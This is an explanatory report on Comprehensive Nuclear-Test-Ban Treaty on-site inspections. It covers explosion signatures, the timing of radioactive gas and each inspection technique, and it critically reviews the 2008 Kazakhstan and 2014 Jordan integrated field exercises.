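An underground nuclear explosion vaporizes and melts the rock around the device, and the pressure pushes the surrounding rock outwards to form a cavity. When the pressure drops, the roof usually falls in, and the collapse spreads upwards, leaving a column of rubble called a chimney. If the chimney reaches the surface, the ground sinks and leaves a crater.

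Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Visual Inspection for CTBT Verification* (1997) estimates that an explosion of 1,000 tonnes (one kiloton) makes a cavity with a radius of 4 to 12 metres, crushes rock out to 30 or 40 metres, cracks it out to 80 or 120 metres, and can shift the ground slightly but permanently out to about a kilometre. These distances grow with the cube root of the yield, so an explosion eight times as powerful damages rock only twice as far away. At 500 tonnes, the level that the monitoring network can detect anywhere, the distances would be about a fifth smaller than at one kiloton.

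A state that wanted to hide a test would bury it deeply. In Nevada, a depth of 90 to 125 metres was enough to contain the radioactivity of a one-kiloton explosion. Avoiding a crater required at least 110 metres in hard rock and up to 240 metres in soft rock. The shock at the surface weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the depth cuts the shaking directly above the device to an eighth.

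The preparations are harder to hide, because the state must first drill a wide shaft or dig a tunnel. According to the Los Alamos report, other signs include mud pits from drilling, unusually good roads, security fences, and the expensive coaxial or fibre-optic cables that carry measurements away from the device. A state could disguise much of this by testing in a working mine, where drilling and heaps of rock are normal. Muffling the explosion by decoupling would require removing more rock. The report cites an estimate that fully muffling a 50-kiloton explosion 1.2 kilometres down would take a chamber big enough for a 35-storey building, though small tests need much less.

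Most of the durations for surface evidence in this table come from Henderson's *Primer on Use of Multi-Spectral and Infra Red Imaging for On-Site Inspections* (2010).

| Evidence | How long it lasts | How inspectors look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stress in plants | Strongest after two to three days, low after a week | Imaging |
| Fresh traffic on dirt roads | Days to weeks | Imaging, visual observation |
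| Disturbed soil | Weeks in dry weather, hours to days in rain or wind | Imaging, visual observation |
| Aftershocks | Many at first, then rapidly fewer; some for months | Seismometers |
| Xenon-133 | Half decays every 5.2 days | Gas samples |
| Argon-37 | Half decays every 35 days | Gas samples |
| Cables, pipes and debris | Weeks to months on the surface, longer if buried | Visual observation, magnetic mapping, radar |
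| Cavity, rubble and cracked rock | Many years | Seismic, gravity and electrical surveys |

### How much gas is left, and when it reaches the surface

Splitting uranium or plutonium produces several radioactive forms of xenon, including xenon-133. Aalseth, Day and colleagues (2010) explain in *Measurement of 37Ar to support technology for On-site Inspection* that argon-37 forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the surrounding rock. Xenon and argon are noble gases, which do not bind chemically to rock, so they can travel through cracks to the surface.

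After *t* days, the share of a radioactive gas that remains is 2^(−t/T), where *T* is its half-life. For xenon-133 on day 9, this gives 2^(−9/5.24), or about 30 per cent. The table assumes that a state requests the inspection on the day of the explosion and that everyone uses the maximum time allowed.

| Days after the explosion | Stage of the inspection | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|---|
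| 9 | Work begins | 30% | 84% |
| 29 | Progress report is due | 2% | 56% |
| 64 | Inspection ends without an extension | 0.02% | 28% |
| 134 | Last possible day | Practically none | 7% |

If the request came two weeks after the explosion, only about 5 per cent of the xenon-133 and 63 per cent of the argon-37 would remain when work began. These figures exclude the xenon produced as radioactive iodine decays after the explosion, which matters mainly in the first few days.

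An explosion produces so much xenon that a small percentage of it can still be enough to detect. In April 2013, monitoring stations in Japan and Russia detected xenon from a North Korean test carried out almost two months earlier, although less than a tenth of one per cent of the xenon-133 could have remained by then. *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions* (Carrigan, Sun and colleagues, 2016) refers to an earlier model in which inspectors could detect xenon-133 even if they began several months after the explosion.

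Inspectors can detect gas at the surface only if it escapes from the cavity. If the rock above the cavity fails at once, gas escapes almost immediately. If the rock holds, heat from the explosion drives gas up through cracks during the first days and weeks. After that, changes in air pressure move most of the gas. Falling pressure draws it up through the cracks and rising pressure pushes it back down, but some soaks into the rock beside the cracks and stays there, so the gas climbs a little with each cycle. This process, barometric pumping, is the main reason gas may surface weeks or months after an explosion, as *Predicting multiphase flow and tracer transport for an underground chemical explosive test* explains. People can also release gas late by opening a tunnel or drilling into the cavity, which *Evaluation of subsurface transport processes of delayed gas signatures* mentions as a possible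 cause of the 2013 detections.

Carrigan's team measured how fast gas can travel at the site of a 1989 nuclear test in Nevada. The device had exploded 600 metres down, and the top of the rubble chimney was 200 metres below the surface. For ten days in 2012 they pumped air mixed with a harmless tracer gas into the chimney. This raised the pressure by about 40 millibars, which they estimated was only 10 to 20 per cent of the pressure that heat from an explosion would supply. The tracer reached the surface directly above in less than two days, whereas their model predicted that changes in air pressure alone would take months to bring it up. Concentrations still varied almost a hundredfold with the weather, and at one sampling point the tracer vanished when air pressure rose and reappeared when it fell.

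The rock at that site has deep vertical cracks, which may have helped the gas rise quickly. Carrigan, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Gas transport across the low-permeability containment zone of an underground nuclear explosion*, studied a site with much less permeable rock, where a test had taken place in a tunnel. Even there they found strong evidence that gas reached the surface during a spell of low pressure, through fractures too narrow to see.

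These results give inspectors reason to start sampling early, when less of the gas has decayed and heat may still be pushing it upwards. But one early sample is not enough, because the gas may not have reached the surface yet or rising air pressure may have kept it underground. Argon-37 becomes more important as time passes because it decays more slowly than xenon-133. If gas first surfaced on day 40, about 45 per cent of the argon-37 would remain but only about 0.5 per cent of the xenon-133.

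### The initial period

Paragraph 69 of the Protocol lists the techniques from (a) to (h). Items (a) to (e) belong to the initial period, (f) and (g) to the continuation period, and (h) is drilling. CTBTO's *On-site inspection techniques* explains this order as a move from less to more intrusive methods. The order also suits the evidence, because the techniques for detecting gas and aftershocks are in the initial period.

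**Position finding** uses satellite navigation and surveying equipment to confirm the boundaries of the area and record the coordinates of every sample and photograph. An error could send a team outside the area or back to the wrong spot. Maps can cause such errors because the same coordinates in two national mapping systems may refer to points more than 100 metres apart.

**The overflight** should take place as soon as practicable. The aircraft, which the host may supply, must be fairly slow, may fly no higher than 1,500 metres above the ground and may carry up to four inspectors. The 12 hours of flying are enough for a quick look at the whole area, because parallel lines one kilometre apart would add up to about 1,000 kilometres, or ten hours at 100 kilometres per hour. From the air, however, a quarry or building site may look like preparations for a test, and a former test site may have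 dozens of old craters.

**Visual observation** on the ground takes much longer. The Los Alamos report estimates that two geologists could map the surface effects of a small test in several days, while mapping those of a larger test in rugged terrain might take four geologists several weeks. Both estimates are for geologists who already know where to look. They would search for cracks that spread out from one point or form rings around it, along with fallen rocks, loosened soil and traces of drilling.

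Vegetation and soil can hide these signs. After an 80-kiloton test on Amchitka Island, Alaska, in 1965, turf and peat concealed more than 90 per cent of the ground in the cracked zone. In the soft soil of one Nevada valley, cracks filled with sediment fairly quickly. Earthquakes also open cracks, but these usually follow a fault and extend over a larger area. The report argues that an inspection that finds nothing should not reassure anyone, because something caused the signal that led to the request. If inspectors find neither a natural nor a man-made explanation, they have probably missed it.

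**Multispectral and infrared imaging** records many separate bands of light, including some that people cannot see. The images can show soil that differs from its surroundings, or whether vehicles have used a dirt road recently. According to Henderson, this could help inspectors tell new disturbances from old ones, which would be especially useful at a former test site. Rain, snow and dust can mask the differences.

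Imaging works best from the air, where it can cover large areas quickly, but inspectors may use it there only on additional flights that the host has agreed to. Ordinary aircraft windows block part of the infrared light, so the crew may need a special window or an open door. Some of the evidence may disappear before these flights take place. Above an underground chemical explosion of about one kiloton in Nevada, plant stress peaked after 56 hours and had largely faded after seven days, two days before the latest date for inspectors to start work.

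Heat is a doubtful clue as well. Henderson calculates that a one-kiloton explosion 200 metres down would warm the rock above it by an average of only 0.06 degrees Celsius, and that the heat would take more than 200 years to reach the surface through solid rock. Hot water, steam or air rising through cracks could warm the surface sooner. Two studies found spots up to 8 degrees warmer near old test sites, one of them using measurements taken 2 to 25 years after the explosions. How soon such spots form is unknown.

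**Gamma surveys** measure radiation from radioactive material on or near the surface. Inspectors mostly use detectors mounted on vehicles and carry smaller ones by hand. A vehicle surveying a strip 100 metres wide at 20 kilometres per hour for eight hours a day would cover 16 square kilometres a day. Four vehicles would need more than two weeks to survey a full-size area, even if they could drive everywhere. An aerial survey would be faster, but it again requires the host's consent.

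High radiation readings may come from natural rock or from fallout left by earlier tests. Detectors measure the energy of the radiation as well as its strength, which helps inspectors identify the source. A low reading does not rule out a test, because rock blocks the radiation from a deep cavity and a well-contained explosion may release almost nothing except gas.

**Environmental sampling** covers soil, plants, water, air and gas from the upper layers of the ground. Each sample represents one spot. A typical radioxenon sample is about 2,000 litres of soil gas, according to Carrigan and colleagues. If gas-filled pores make up a tenth of the ground, the pump has to draw all the gas from 20 cubic metres of it, and may pull in outside air that dilutes the sample. Inspectors can check for this by measuring radon, a natural radioactive gas that is more concentrated underground. If radon falls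 during pumping, outside air is probably leaking in.

Radon may also show inspectors where to sample. In the 2012 experiment, radon rose to 10 to 15 times its later level while the scientists kept the chimney under pressure. They suggest that an unusually high reading could indicate gas rising from an explosion, but they tested this at only one site.

Other sources can produce the same gases. Factories that make radioactive material for medicine release xenon, sometimes in a mixture that looks just like the one from a nuclear explosion (*Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle*, 2020). Carrigan and colleagues warn that, in the first ten days, analysts may also mistake xenon from an explosion for a civilian release if they ignore how differently xenon and the iodine it comes from move through rock.

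Argon-37 could help to settle such cases, but it also occurs naturally. *Development of a low-level Ar-37 calibration standard* (2016) gives a natural background in soil gas of roughly 1 to 200 millibecquerels per cubic metre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), although CTBTO's 2009 brochure said that there was none. The detector that Aalseth and colleagues built could measure concentrations down to about 45 millibecquerels per cubic metre, well within that range. Inspectors who find argon-37 therefore also need to know how much is normal for the local soil, for instance from samples taken elsewhere in the area.

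Whenever possible, the team must analyse samples on site. It may send them to outside laboratories only if it shows that it cannot do the analysis itself, and at least two laboratories must then examine them to protect the host against a single laboratory's mistake. Sending samples away also has a drawback, because the xenon decays during transport.

**Aftershock monitoring** covers more ground than any other technique once the instruments are in place. The CTBTO plans for about 40 groups of four seismometers each. Spread evenly over a full-size inspection area, the groups would be about 5 kilometres apart, and they could record day and night while the inspectors work elsewhere. Aftershocks soon become rarer, so setting up the network is one of the team's most urgent tasks.

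The positions of the aftershocks help to show whether an explosion or an earthquake caused them. Aftershocks of an explosion tend to cluster around the cavity at shallow depth, while those of an earthquake usually lie along a fault, sometimes more than 10 kilometres down. The two patterns may be harder to distinguish if an explosion releases stress in a nearby fault, because some of the aftershocks then line up along it. Mine blasts, rock falls in tunnels and small natural earthquakes may also add signals unrelated to a test.

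### From 1,000 square kilometres to a few points

The search starts before the team leaves, with a first map of roads, faults and human activity. The Los Alamos report describes how inspectors could draw this map from satellite images, old maps, geological records and seismic data, then check it on the ground and add to it.

In the field, the CTBTO uses what it calls an information-led search logic. According to the CTBTO's *On-site Inspection Procedures and Methodology*, the inspection team divides the area into search zones and asks specific questions about each, such as whether anybody has drilled there recently. It plans missions that could answer these questions, ranks them, and assigns people and equipment to the most important. Small field teams carry out the missions and report their findings, which the inspectors enter on a shared digital map called GIMO. The team then reviews all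 the findings and decides what to do next. *Overview of Inspection Team Functionality and Field Team Functionality* (2023) divides this work into three cycles, called logic, decision and operation.

The team should revisit its ranking after every result. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an explosion took place in valley A and a 20 per cent chance that it was in valley B. The remaining 40 per cent covers other locations and the possibility that there was no explosion. A field team samples gas in valley A and finds nothing. If a sample would detect an explosion only half the time, the chance for valley A falls to 25 per cent. The chance for valley B rises to 25 per cent, although nobody has been there, so the two now deserve equal attention. If a sample would detect an explosion nine times out of ten, the chance for valley A would fall to 6 per cent and the team could turn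 to valley B.

Gas samples depend so much on the weather and the rock that a clean sample can miss an explosion. Inspectors should therefore be slow to rule out a place with aftershocks beneath it on the basis of one clean sample. A second visit while the air pressure is falling may be more useful than a first visit to a weaker candidate.

Reviewing the ranking also helps a team decide which evidence to collect first. A suspicious cable will probably still be there next week, but xenon will have lost more than half its radioactivity by then. The team could send gas samplers to a few promising places before the wider survey is finished, and accept that some trips will be wasted.

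In the 2014 exercise, the inspection team used satellite images, overflights, seismometers, visual observation and radiation measurements to narrow the full area to more than 20 smaller ones, its leader, Gregor Malich, told IPS (*Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test*, 2014). It then inspected these in more detail. Five field teams each visiting one place a day would need four days to visit 20 places once and twelve days to visit them three times. Twelve days is more than half of the 20 days of fieldwork that an inspection team can count on before its progress report.

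### The continuation period

Once the Council lets the inspection continue, the team may use instruments that examine the ground itself. These surveys are slow and cover very limited areas, according to the CTBTO's brochure, so they make sense only at places the earlier work has singled out.

| Technique | What it measures | What it might find | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance seismometry | How underground features vibrate, or change passing seismic waves | Cavities and rubble | Natural caves, mine tunnels |
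| Active seismic survey | Waves that the team itself sends into the ground | Cavity, rubble and cracked rock | Faults and uneven rock layers |
| Magnetic mapping | Small changes in the Earth's magnetic field | Pipes, cables, shafts and foundations | Scrap metal, fences, iron-rich rock |
| Gravity mapping | Tiny differences in the pull of gravity | Cavities, tunnels and loosened rock | Hills, natural caves, changes in rock type |
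| Ground-penetrating radar | Radio waves reflected from objects in the ground | Shallow buried equipment | Roots, boulders and soil layers; wet clay weakens the signal |
| Electrical conductivity | How easily current flows through the ground | Metal within a few metres of the surface; deeper, cavities and changes in groundwater | Natural groundwater, ore, buried pipes |

Magnetic mapping on foot is slow. If two inspectors carry a magnetometer along lines 10 metres apart and walk 20 kilometres a day, they would need about five days to cover one square kilometre. They would need less than half a day for a square 200 metres on each side, roughly the width of the cracked zone around a one-kiloton explosion. Mapping from an aircraft is faster but may miss small objects.

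Active seismic surveys come closest to producing a picture of the cavity. Inspectors set off vibrations at one point and record how long the waves take to reach a row of sensors. Broken rock slows the waves, and a boundary between different materials reflects them. The team can first lay out sensors in a fan to check a larger area for slow spots, then survey the most interesting spots along a line or in three dimensions. In simple, flat rock layers, a rubble zone may stand out clearly. Where faults have broken the layers into blocks, as in parts of Nevada, the rubble is much harder to tell from its surroundings.

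Resonance seismometry could use vibrations from natural or other sources, but it is less ready for use. Summers and Bramnik's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)* lists no capability for processing its data.

Gravity mapping has trouble detecting small, deep cavities. The CTBTO says that, depending on the rock, a one-kiloton explosion at a depth of 200 metres could leave a cavity about 17 metres across. In rock with a density of 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre, the missing mass would weaken gravity at the surface by only about one part in a billion. Raising the instrument by 3.5 millimetres would have the same effect, so inspectors would have to measure the height of every reading very precisely. The cavity might be easier to detect if it collapsed, because some of the empty space would move closer to the surface. A state might dig a larger chamber to muffle the seismic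 signal of a test, which is called decoupling. A chamber three times as wide would produce a gravity signal 27 times as strong at the same depth, so decoupling may make the site easier to find with a gravity survey.

Changes in groundwater may extend beyond the cavity. The Geological Society expects the heat of an explosion to disrupt the water table, and deep electrical measurements could detect this. In a mining area, though, pumping also changes the water table.

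None of these six techniques can replace radioactive samples, because a large chemical explosion could also leave a cavity, a shaft and a zone of broken rock.

### Drilling

Drilling collects radioactive material from where the device exploded. Solid or molten rock from there may be highly radioactive, so the crew needs strict protection. The samples go elsewhere for further analysis. Inspectors would normally propose drilling only after other techniques had located a likely cavity.

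Drillers would need to know the cavity's position very accurately. With the rig directly above the centre of a cavity 17 metres across and 200 metres down, the hole would miss if it leaned by more than about 2.4 degrees. Any error in the estimated position would reduce that margin. The earlier surveys also help the crew choose its equipment by showing the kind of rock and terrain it will face. Hawkins, of Los Alamos, adds that the time since the event matters, and that a device placed in a vertical shaft presents different drilling problems from one in a horizontal tunnel.

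At a former test site, the drill might enter a cavity from an old, legal explosion. Analysts could estimate the explosion's age from the ratio of short-lived to long-lived radioactive substances. Dating it to the time of the suspected event would give the Council much stronger evidence than a trace of gas in the soil. Summers and Bramnik describe the CTBTO's drilling capability as only a concept, so this remains theoretical for now.

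## What happened in the 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan?

In September 2008 the Preparatory Commission sent about 40 surrogate inspectors to a former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan to investigate a fictional event. After about three weeks they correctly reported no evidence of a nuclear explosion. This first Integrated Field Exercise showed that a large international team could live and work in a remote place and run most of its instruments there. It could not show whether the team would have recognized a real explosion, because there was none to find and the people running the exercise had to make up the results of the radioactive sampling.

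### The setting and the script

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk between 1949 and 1989, 340 of them underground, according to Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*. The inspection area measured 25 kilometres by 40, the full 1,000 square kilometres that the treaty allows, and contained about 30 old boreholes. The Commission had already held smaller exercises in Kazakhstan in 1999, 2002 and 2005.

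In the script, the area belonged to Arcania, a fictional state that had openly tested nuclear weapons until 1989. On 22 August the monitoring network recorded an event of magnitude 4 there. Arcania blamed a shallow earthquake about 20 kilometres from the estimated location. Its neighbour Fiducia did not believe this and requested an inspection. Fiducia pointed to increased military activity near the site, and said it had detected radioactive caesium-137 a few days after the event. The Executive Council, also fictional, approved the request on 27 August.

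Kazakhstan supplied the land, a helicopter with pilots, and about 50 support staff, but a group of five led by John Walker, a British disarmament expert, played the inspected state. Wang Jun, from the Commission's staff, led the inspectors.

The sources disagree about how many people took part. In her eyewitness report, *Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania*, Johnson (2008) counted 185 people at the camp, 39 of them inspectors, while Arms Control Today gave 200 and 40. According to the CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08)* (2008), the team had 49 members, with no more than 40 in the field at once. If all 49 were in Kazakhstan at the same time, a real inspection could not do the same, because the Protocol's limit of 40 covers team members anywhere in the country.

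The Commission spent about 6 million dollars on the exercise, and the European Union and eight states contributed additional money or equipment. Tibor Tóth, then head of the Commission's staff, said preparations had taken three years and that about a third of the staff had worked intensively on them for six months. His remarks appear in a leaked US diplomatic cable of September 2009 about a meeting of Working Group B, the body in which signatory states discuss verification.

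The inspection in the exercise lasted only 23 days, with fieldwork on 17 of them. A real inspection may last up to 60 days without an extension.

### From Almaty to the camp

On 1 September Wang handed Walker the mandate in Almaty, which stood in for Arcania's capital. Arcania accepted it but objected at once to the plans for overflights. It wanted to keep the helicopter out of one large zone and restrict it in another, and it argued that the treaty entitled the team to only one overflight. The Protocol largely supports Arcania on the last point, because further flights need the host's consent. Arcania also wanted to close several places to the team, for reasons that included national security, contamination from old tests and unexploded shells from a recent military exercise. It turned away Fiducia's observer.

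The next day everybody took a 21-hour train to Semey, formerly Semipalatinsk. Buses then took them deep into the test site, driving for about eight hours and ending on a dirt track. They reached the camp, a couple of kilometres outside the inspection area, at dusk on 3 September. By then the team had been in the country for about two and a half days, a day longer than the 36 hours the Protocol normally allows for this journey.

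That evening Arcania's equipment specialist found broken seals on many containers. The inspectors replied that many of the seals had broken after the containers entered the country, but he insisted on checking the contents. The packing lists also failed to match the team's equipment lists. These checks and the safety briefings took up the next morning, so the first overflight, planned for that day, did not take place. In the afternoon of 4 September small groups went out to take photographs and place the first seismometers. By then the 72 hours that the treaty allows between arrival and the start of work had almost run out.

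Then a storm arrived, with heavy rain, gales and freezing nights. It grounded the helicopter for at least two more days and at its worst stopped all work in the inspection area. In a brochure before the exercise, CTBTO (2008) had said that the inspectors would start with an empty field and build their own camp. About 30 tents were already standing when they arrived, but most of the team still spent the first day on the camp, and the weather made it harder to finish.

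### How the search narrowed

The inspectors had to get their first view of the area from Russian vans, which crossed the grassland by satellite navigation because there were few roads. When the helicopter finally took off, it carried four inspectors, two Arcanians who made sure it kept to the agreed route, an observer and an evaluator. Old craters, boreholes and ruined buildings were easy to see from the air and made it harder to notice anything new.

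Time on the ground was short even in good weather. To limit exposure to radiation, nobody could spend more than six hours a day in the inspection area, and driving used up part of that. Over 17 days, each person could spend at most 102 hours there. Even if 40 people had gone out every day, they would have had only about four person-hours for each square kilometre, including driving.

The seismic team set up 27 small groups of seismometers and two single stations, which covered 80 to 90 per cent of the area. After about ten days it had recorded no aftershocks that pointed to a nuclear explosion and, according to Johnson's *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania* (2008), none that supported Arcania's claim of an earthquake. The team added three more stations next to the zones it could not enter.

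Gamma surveys found several radioactive hotspots, most of which seemed to come from the old Soviet tests. The inspectors also wanted to measure radiation from the air over the no-fly zone. After several rounds of talks, Arcania agreed, provided that nobody on board carried a camera or binoculars. The two sides also discussed putting blinds on the helicopter's windows.

The inspectors took more than 400 photographs, and the Arcanians removed some of them from the log as irrelevant or secret. Among the things the inspectors noticed were:

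- trucks and trailers beside a borehole where nobody was building anything;
- a patch of scraped ground;
- an orange trailer and a tent with no obvious purpose;
- a new-looking concrete platform about four metres across, covering a borehole.

The exercise's designers had planted about a dozen objects, including these. The inspectors found most of them but could not tell whether they belonged together. On 12 September, nine days after reaching the camp, the team sent its progress report to the fictional Director-General. The team reported no evidence of a recent nuclear explosion and proposed to continue with more intrusive techniques. It gave priority to three areas but refused to rule out the rest, which frustrated the Arcanians.

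An inspected state would naturally want the search to shrink after the first period, but the inspectors had good reason to refuse. They had found no aftershocks to show where the event had taken place, and they had not been inside the no-entry area.

### The dispute over the closed site

The team had wanted to enter that area since 1 September, but Arcania had kept it out for two weeks, saying that soldiers were clearing unexploded shells from an old firing range. On 15 September, the day after the continuation period began, Arcania announced that the clearance had finished and the inspectors could go in. It also declared a restricted-access site of 2 kilometres by 2 kilometres inside the area, the largest the treaty permits. Outside the site, it limited where the inspectors could go, with a 500-metre limit on three sides, and told them which routes to use.

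Wang accepted the closed site but objected to the rules for the land around it. The Protocol appears to support his objection, since it entitles inspectors to place equipment up to the boundary of such a site. Walker cited orders from Arcania's defence department and told him to "take it or leave it". Wang replied that the inspectors would pack up and leave the next day.

That evening Wang discussed the deadlock with the Director-General by conference call. He then met Walker in private and proposed an extra flight with radiation detectors over the closed site. Walker agreed, and the inspection went on.

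This compromise let the inspection continue but did not settle who was right about the 500 metres. It gave the inspectors weaker evidence than they would have had on the ground, because a radiation survey from the air would probably miss a well-contained explosion. Threatening to leave was a doubtful tactic, because a host with something to hide might be happy to see the team go.

The two weeks before the dispute may matter more for a real inspection than the dispute itself. Arcania kept inspectors out of an area larger than any single restricted-access site by calling it dangerous. The treaty limits the size of the places a host may close to protect its secrets, but real hazards, such as unexploded shells, can cover a larger area. A team would find it hard to prove that a danger was invented, and few team leaders would send people into a suspected minefield to check. In a real inspection,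 more than half of the remaining xenon-133 would have decayed during a two-week delay.

### The last days and the hidden truth

In the continuation period the inspectors mapped the magnetic field on foot and from the helicopter, and used radar to look about five metres into the ground and electrical methods to look down to 500 metres and more. They found the effects of the old Soviet tests, including changes in the groundwater, but no sign of a new test. They also drilled holes one metre deep and pumped air from them into plastic bags, the first time a team had sampled the soil for argon-37 in a field exercise.

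On 21 September Walker invited Wang to the closed site to see the orange trailer and the tent, but kept him at a distance. When Wang asked for a sample, Walker collected it himself and handed it over. The treaty allows a host to offer this kind of substitute, but such a sample proves little because the host can pick a clean spot.

The team's preliminary findings, which both sides signed, did not support the suspicion that Arcania had carried out an underground nuclear explosion. Wang stressed that the team was presenting facts and not judging the nature of the event. In its closing account, the CTBTO went further and concluded that the event had most probably been an earthquake. The team had found no aftershocks, so this conclusion seems to have rested mainly on the lack of evidence for anything else.

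According to the script, Arcania had secretly been preparing a nuclear test when a real earthquake struck on 22 August. The tent covered the borehole for the device, the trailer would have held the measuring instruments, and a trench between them was for the cables.

Wang called this scenario "very dubious". The treaty does not ban preparations for a test, and the inspectors had orders to look for signs of an explosion. He added that most states with nuclear weapons still maintain their test sites, so inspectors might find similar equipment there even if no test was about to happen. Walker answered that a real team might well search a site where there was nothing to find, and that false clues were a legitimate way to test how thoroughly the inspectors searched.

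Both had a point. The objects tested whether the inspectors could notice small signs in a very large area, and the inspectors did well. But the exercise could not show whether they would draw the right conclusion from evidence of an actual explosion. Malcolm Coxhead, who led the drafting of the inspection manual and took part in the exercise, told Arms Control Today that simulating a nuclear explosion was not easy, and "we can't let one off for real".

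### What the organization claimed, and how far the evidence supports it

The Commission declared the exercise a success as soon as it ended, before evaluating it. According to CTBTO's *Integrated on-site inspection exercise in Kazakhstan reaches a successful conclusion* (2008), the exercise had demonstrated the capacity to launch and conduct an effective inspection and had provided further proof that the treaty was verifiable. A team of outside experts and Commission staff had watched the whole exercise and expected their observations to fill several hundred pages. The Commission set aside 2009 to analyse them.

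Wang told Arms Control Today that the exercise was "a tremendous success" for a system still under construction. His strongest evidence was that the seismometers detected and located small explosions, apparently equal to a few kilograms of dynamite, that local people set off at the edge of the inspection area on 10 and 11 September. Nobody had planned these explosions, so they were a fair test of the network. The surveys over old test sites were also useful because they showed that the instruments could detect changes that a real nuclear explosion had left in the ground more than 20 years earlier. But the old boreholes were visible on the surface, and it is easier to find an anomaly where one expects it than to find a hidden cavity under unmarked ground.

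The evidence is much weaker for Wang's claim that the inspectors would have found any relevant radioactive substances if they had been present. The gamma surveys matched the real background levels that Kazakh authorities had measured before the exercise. But Kazakhstan, possibly with the support of Russians who used to run the site, did not allow soil sampling, and it let the team collect air samples but not analyse them, so the controllers invented the results. CTBTO's own account differs, saying that inspectors took the air samples to the camp laboratory to be examined with a new Chinese argon detector. Arms Control Today reported that inspectors praised the detector, so they evidently operated it in some form. Either way, the exercise provided no evidence that the team could find a trace of gas from a recent explosion.

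*Can a nuclear test ban be verified?* (Bell, 2009) reports that Andreas Persbo of VERTIC, a London organization that studies verification, watched the exercise and concluded that inspections could detect tests and would improve with American help. The Ploughshares Fund, which supports the treaty, paid for his trip and published Bell's account. The United States government, which had boycotted the work on inspections since 2001, sent nobody, but some independent American experts came as observers and evaluators.

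The test site made the exercise more realistic by giving inspectors real craters, cavities and contamination, which the staff considered a main reason for choosing it. But a state that wanted to test in secret might choose a new place without old craters, or a working mine. The players also had less at stake than real governments. Walker could refuse access without fear of sanctions, and he had no real secrets to protect. The two sides were friendly enough that the Arcanians composed a national anthem and the inspectors reluctantly sang it at a joint barbecue.

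### What went wrong

Some of the problems were ordinary. The modern, computer-controlled generators kept failing because of impurities in the local diesel, and each failure cut off power to the camp. Older Kazakh generators ran without trouble. The electric toilets, which burned the waste, were unreliable, but the tents worked well. Some instruments donated by states arrived just before the exercise, so the inspectors had to learn to use them in the field.

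Other problems concerned the rules. In 2005 the draft inspection manual was 766 pages long and full of unresolved disputes, so signatories had agreed on a shorter, 174-page test manual for the exercise. The test manual still left gaps. The two sides argued about whether Arcania could comment on the progress report before it went to Vienna. Nobody was sure whether a team that accidentally recorded something outside its mandate had to delete only that item or all the data from the same mission. In a real inspection, a host could use such gaps to delay the inspection, or even as a pretext for ending it.

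The exercise suggested that a ban on satellite navigation during inspections was unnecessary. Some states wanted the ban because satellite navigation would allow inspectors to record the exact position of sensitive sites. The team used it throughout without any problems. Arms Control Today considered the ban outdated because anybody could already find detailed satellite images on the internet.

Diplomats were still criticizing the exercise a year later, according to the US cable. The Commission's staff wanted the manual to list the host's duties, because the people playing Arcania had not been aware of some key obligations. This is a little surprising, since they were disarmament experts, and a government that had never thought about inspections would presumably know less. The staff also wanted clearer procedures for marking the boundaries of the inspection area. German delegates thought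 the inspectors had neglected safety at the camp. British delegates recalled that workers had taken the camp apart while the two teams were still there reviewing the final document, and that the inspectors had needed six days to leave the country.

### The 2009 workshop and the plan that followed

Experts met in 2009 to decide what to fix first. According to the *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16*, reviews of the exercise had shown that many parts of the inspection system still needed work, and the Commission could not work on them all at once. The experts named three kinds of gap.

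| Gap | Priorities |
|---|---|
| Technology | Sampling and analysis of radioactive particles and gases; visual observation; multispectral and infrared imaging; active seismic surveys; a better understanding of the signs that an explosion leaves |
| Organization | Health and safety; the support centre in Vienna; a place to store and maintain equipment; data handling and communications |
| Staff | Expertise in several of these areas, which the inspection division did not have |

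The first item on the list is the clearest correction to the early claims of success, because the experts made radioactive sampling a priority for development less than a year after Wang had said that his team would have found any relevant radioactivity. The staff problem could slow everything else, because the Commission needed specialists to develop the missing techniques. The workshop suggested creating more posts or having governments lend experts free of charge.

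The workshop also proposed that the Commission set priorities by comparing how much each technique contributes to an inspection with how ready it is, deciding how self-sufficient a team must be in the field, and setting measurable goals. This would direct money to techniques that matter a great deal but do not yet work well.

Working Group B discussed the workshop's recommendations in August 2009 but did not endorse them. Brazil did not want to approve a workshop's conclusions automatically, and Iran objected to using them in the manual before the states had considered them. The Commission's action plan for 2009 to 2013 received more support, although Brazil and South Africa withheld theirs and several states complained that it lacked priorities or a budget. The plan called for smaller exercises every year and another large one in 2013.

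The Commission also planned to train 50 more surrogate inspectors, doubling their number to 100. Almost none of the candidates governments had nominated had any experience of nuclear matters or inspections, according to the US cable. The inspection budget was due to rise by 23 per cent while the Commission's total budget stayed flat. The second large exercise took place in Jordan in 2014, a year later than planned.

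## What happened in the 2014 exercise in Jordan?

In November 2014 the Preparatory Commission sent 40 surrogate inspectors to the Dead Sea to investigate another fictional event, this time scripted as a nuclear explosion. After about three weeks in the field, they had detected radioactive xenon and argon in soil gas from an old quarry, which experts at the exercise took as a sign of an underground nuclear test. The result is better evidence than the one from Kazakhstan because the field laboratory had to measure real radioactive gas. But the designers had added the gas to the samples, so the exercise did not test whether gas from an actual explosion would have come up through the rock.

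### Designing a test that never took place

Jordan has no history of nuclear testing, so the designers had to create nearly all the evidence. Mackby, who attended as a technical observer, writes in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (2015) that senior experts from seven countries, including China, Russia and the United States, developed the scenario. Several had worked on nuclear tests for years. Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos chaired the group, which started work in November 2012 and compared 150 possible locations on maps and aerial photographs. Gordon MacLeod, who managed the exercise for the CTBTO, said the designers first asked what a real test would look like to the monitoring network, then worked backwards to the conditions on the ground.

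Mackby's account and Labak, Sussman and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques*, describe several kinds of artificial evidence:

- a modelled seismic signal, which the designers gave the inspectors as the event behind the request;
- three real chemical explosions, which sent out seismic waves;
- borehole casings and pipes under the surface, and patches of altered ground;
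- radioactive noble gases, which the controllers injected into some samples before the laboratory analysed them.

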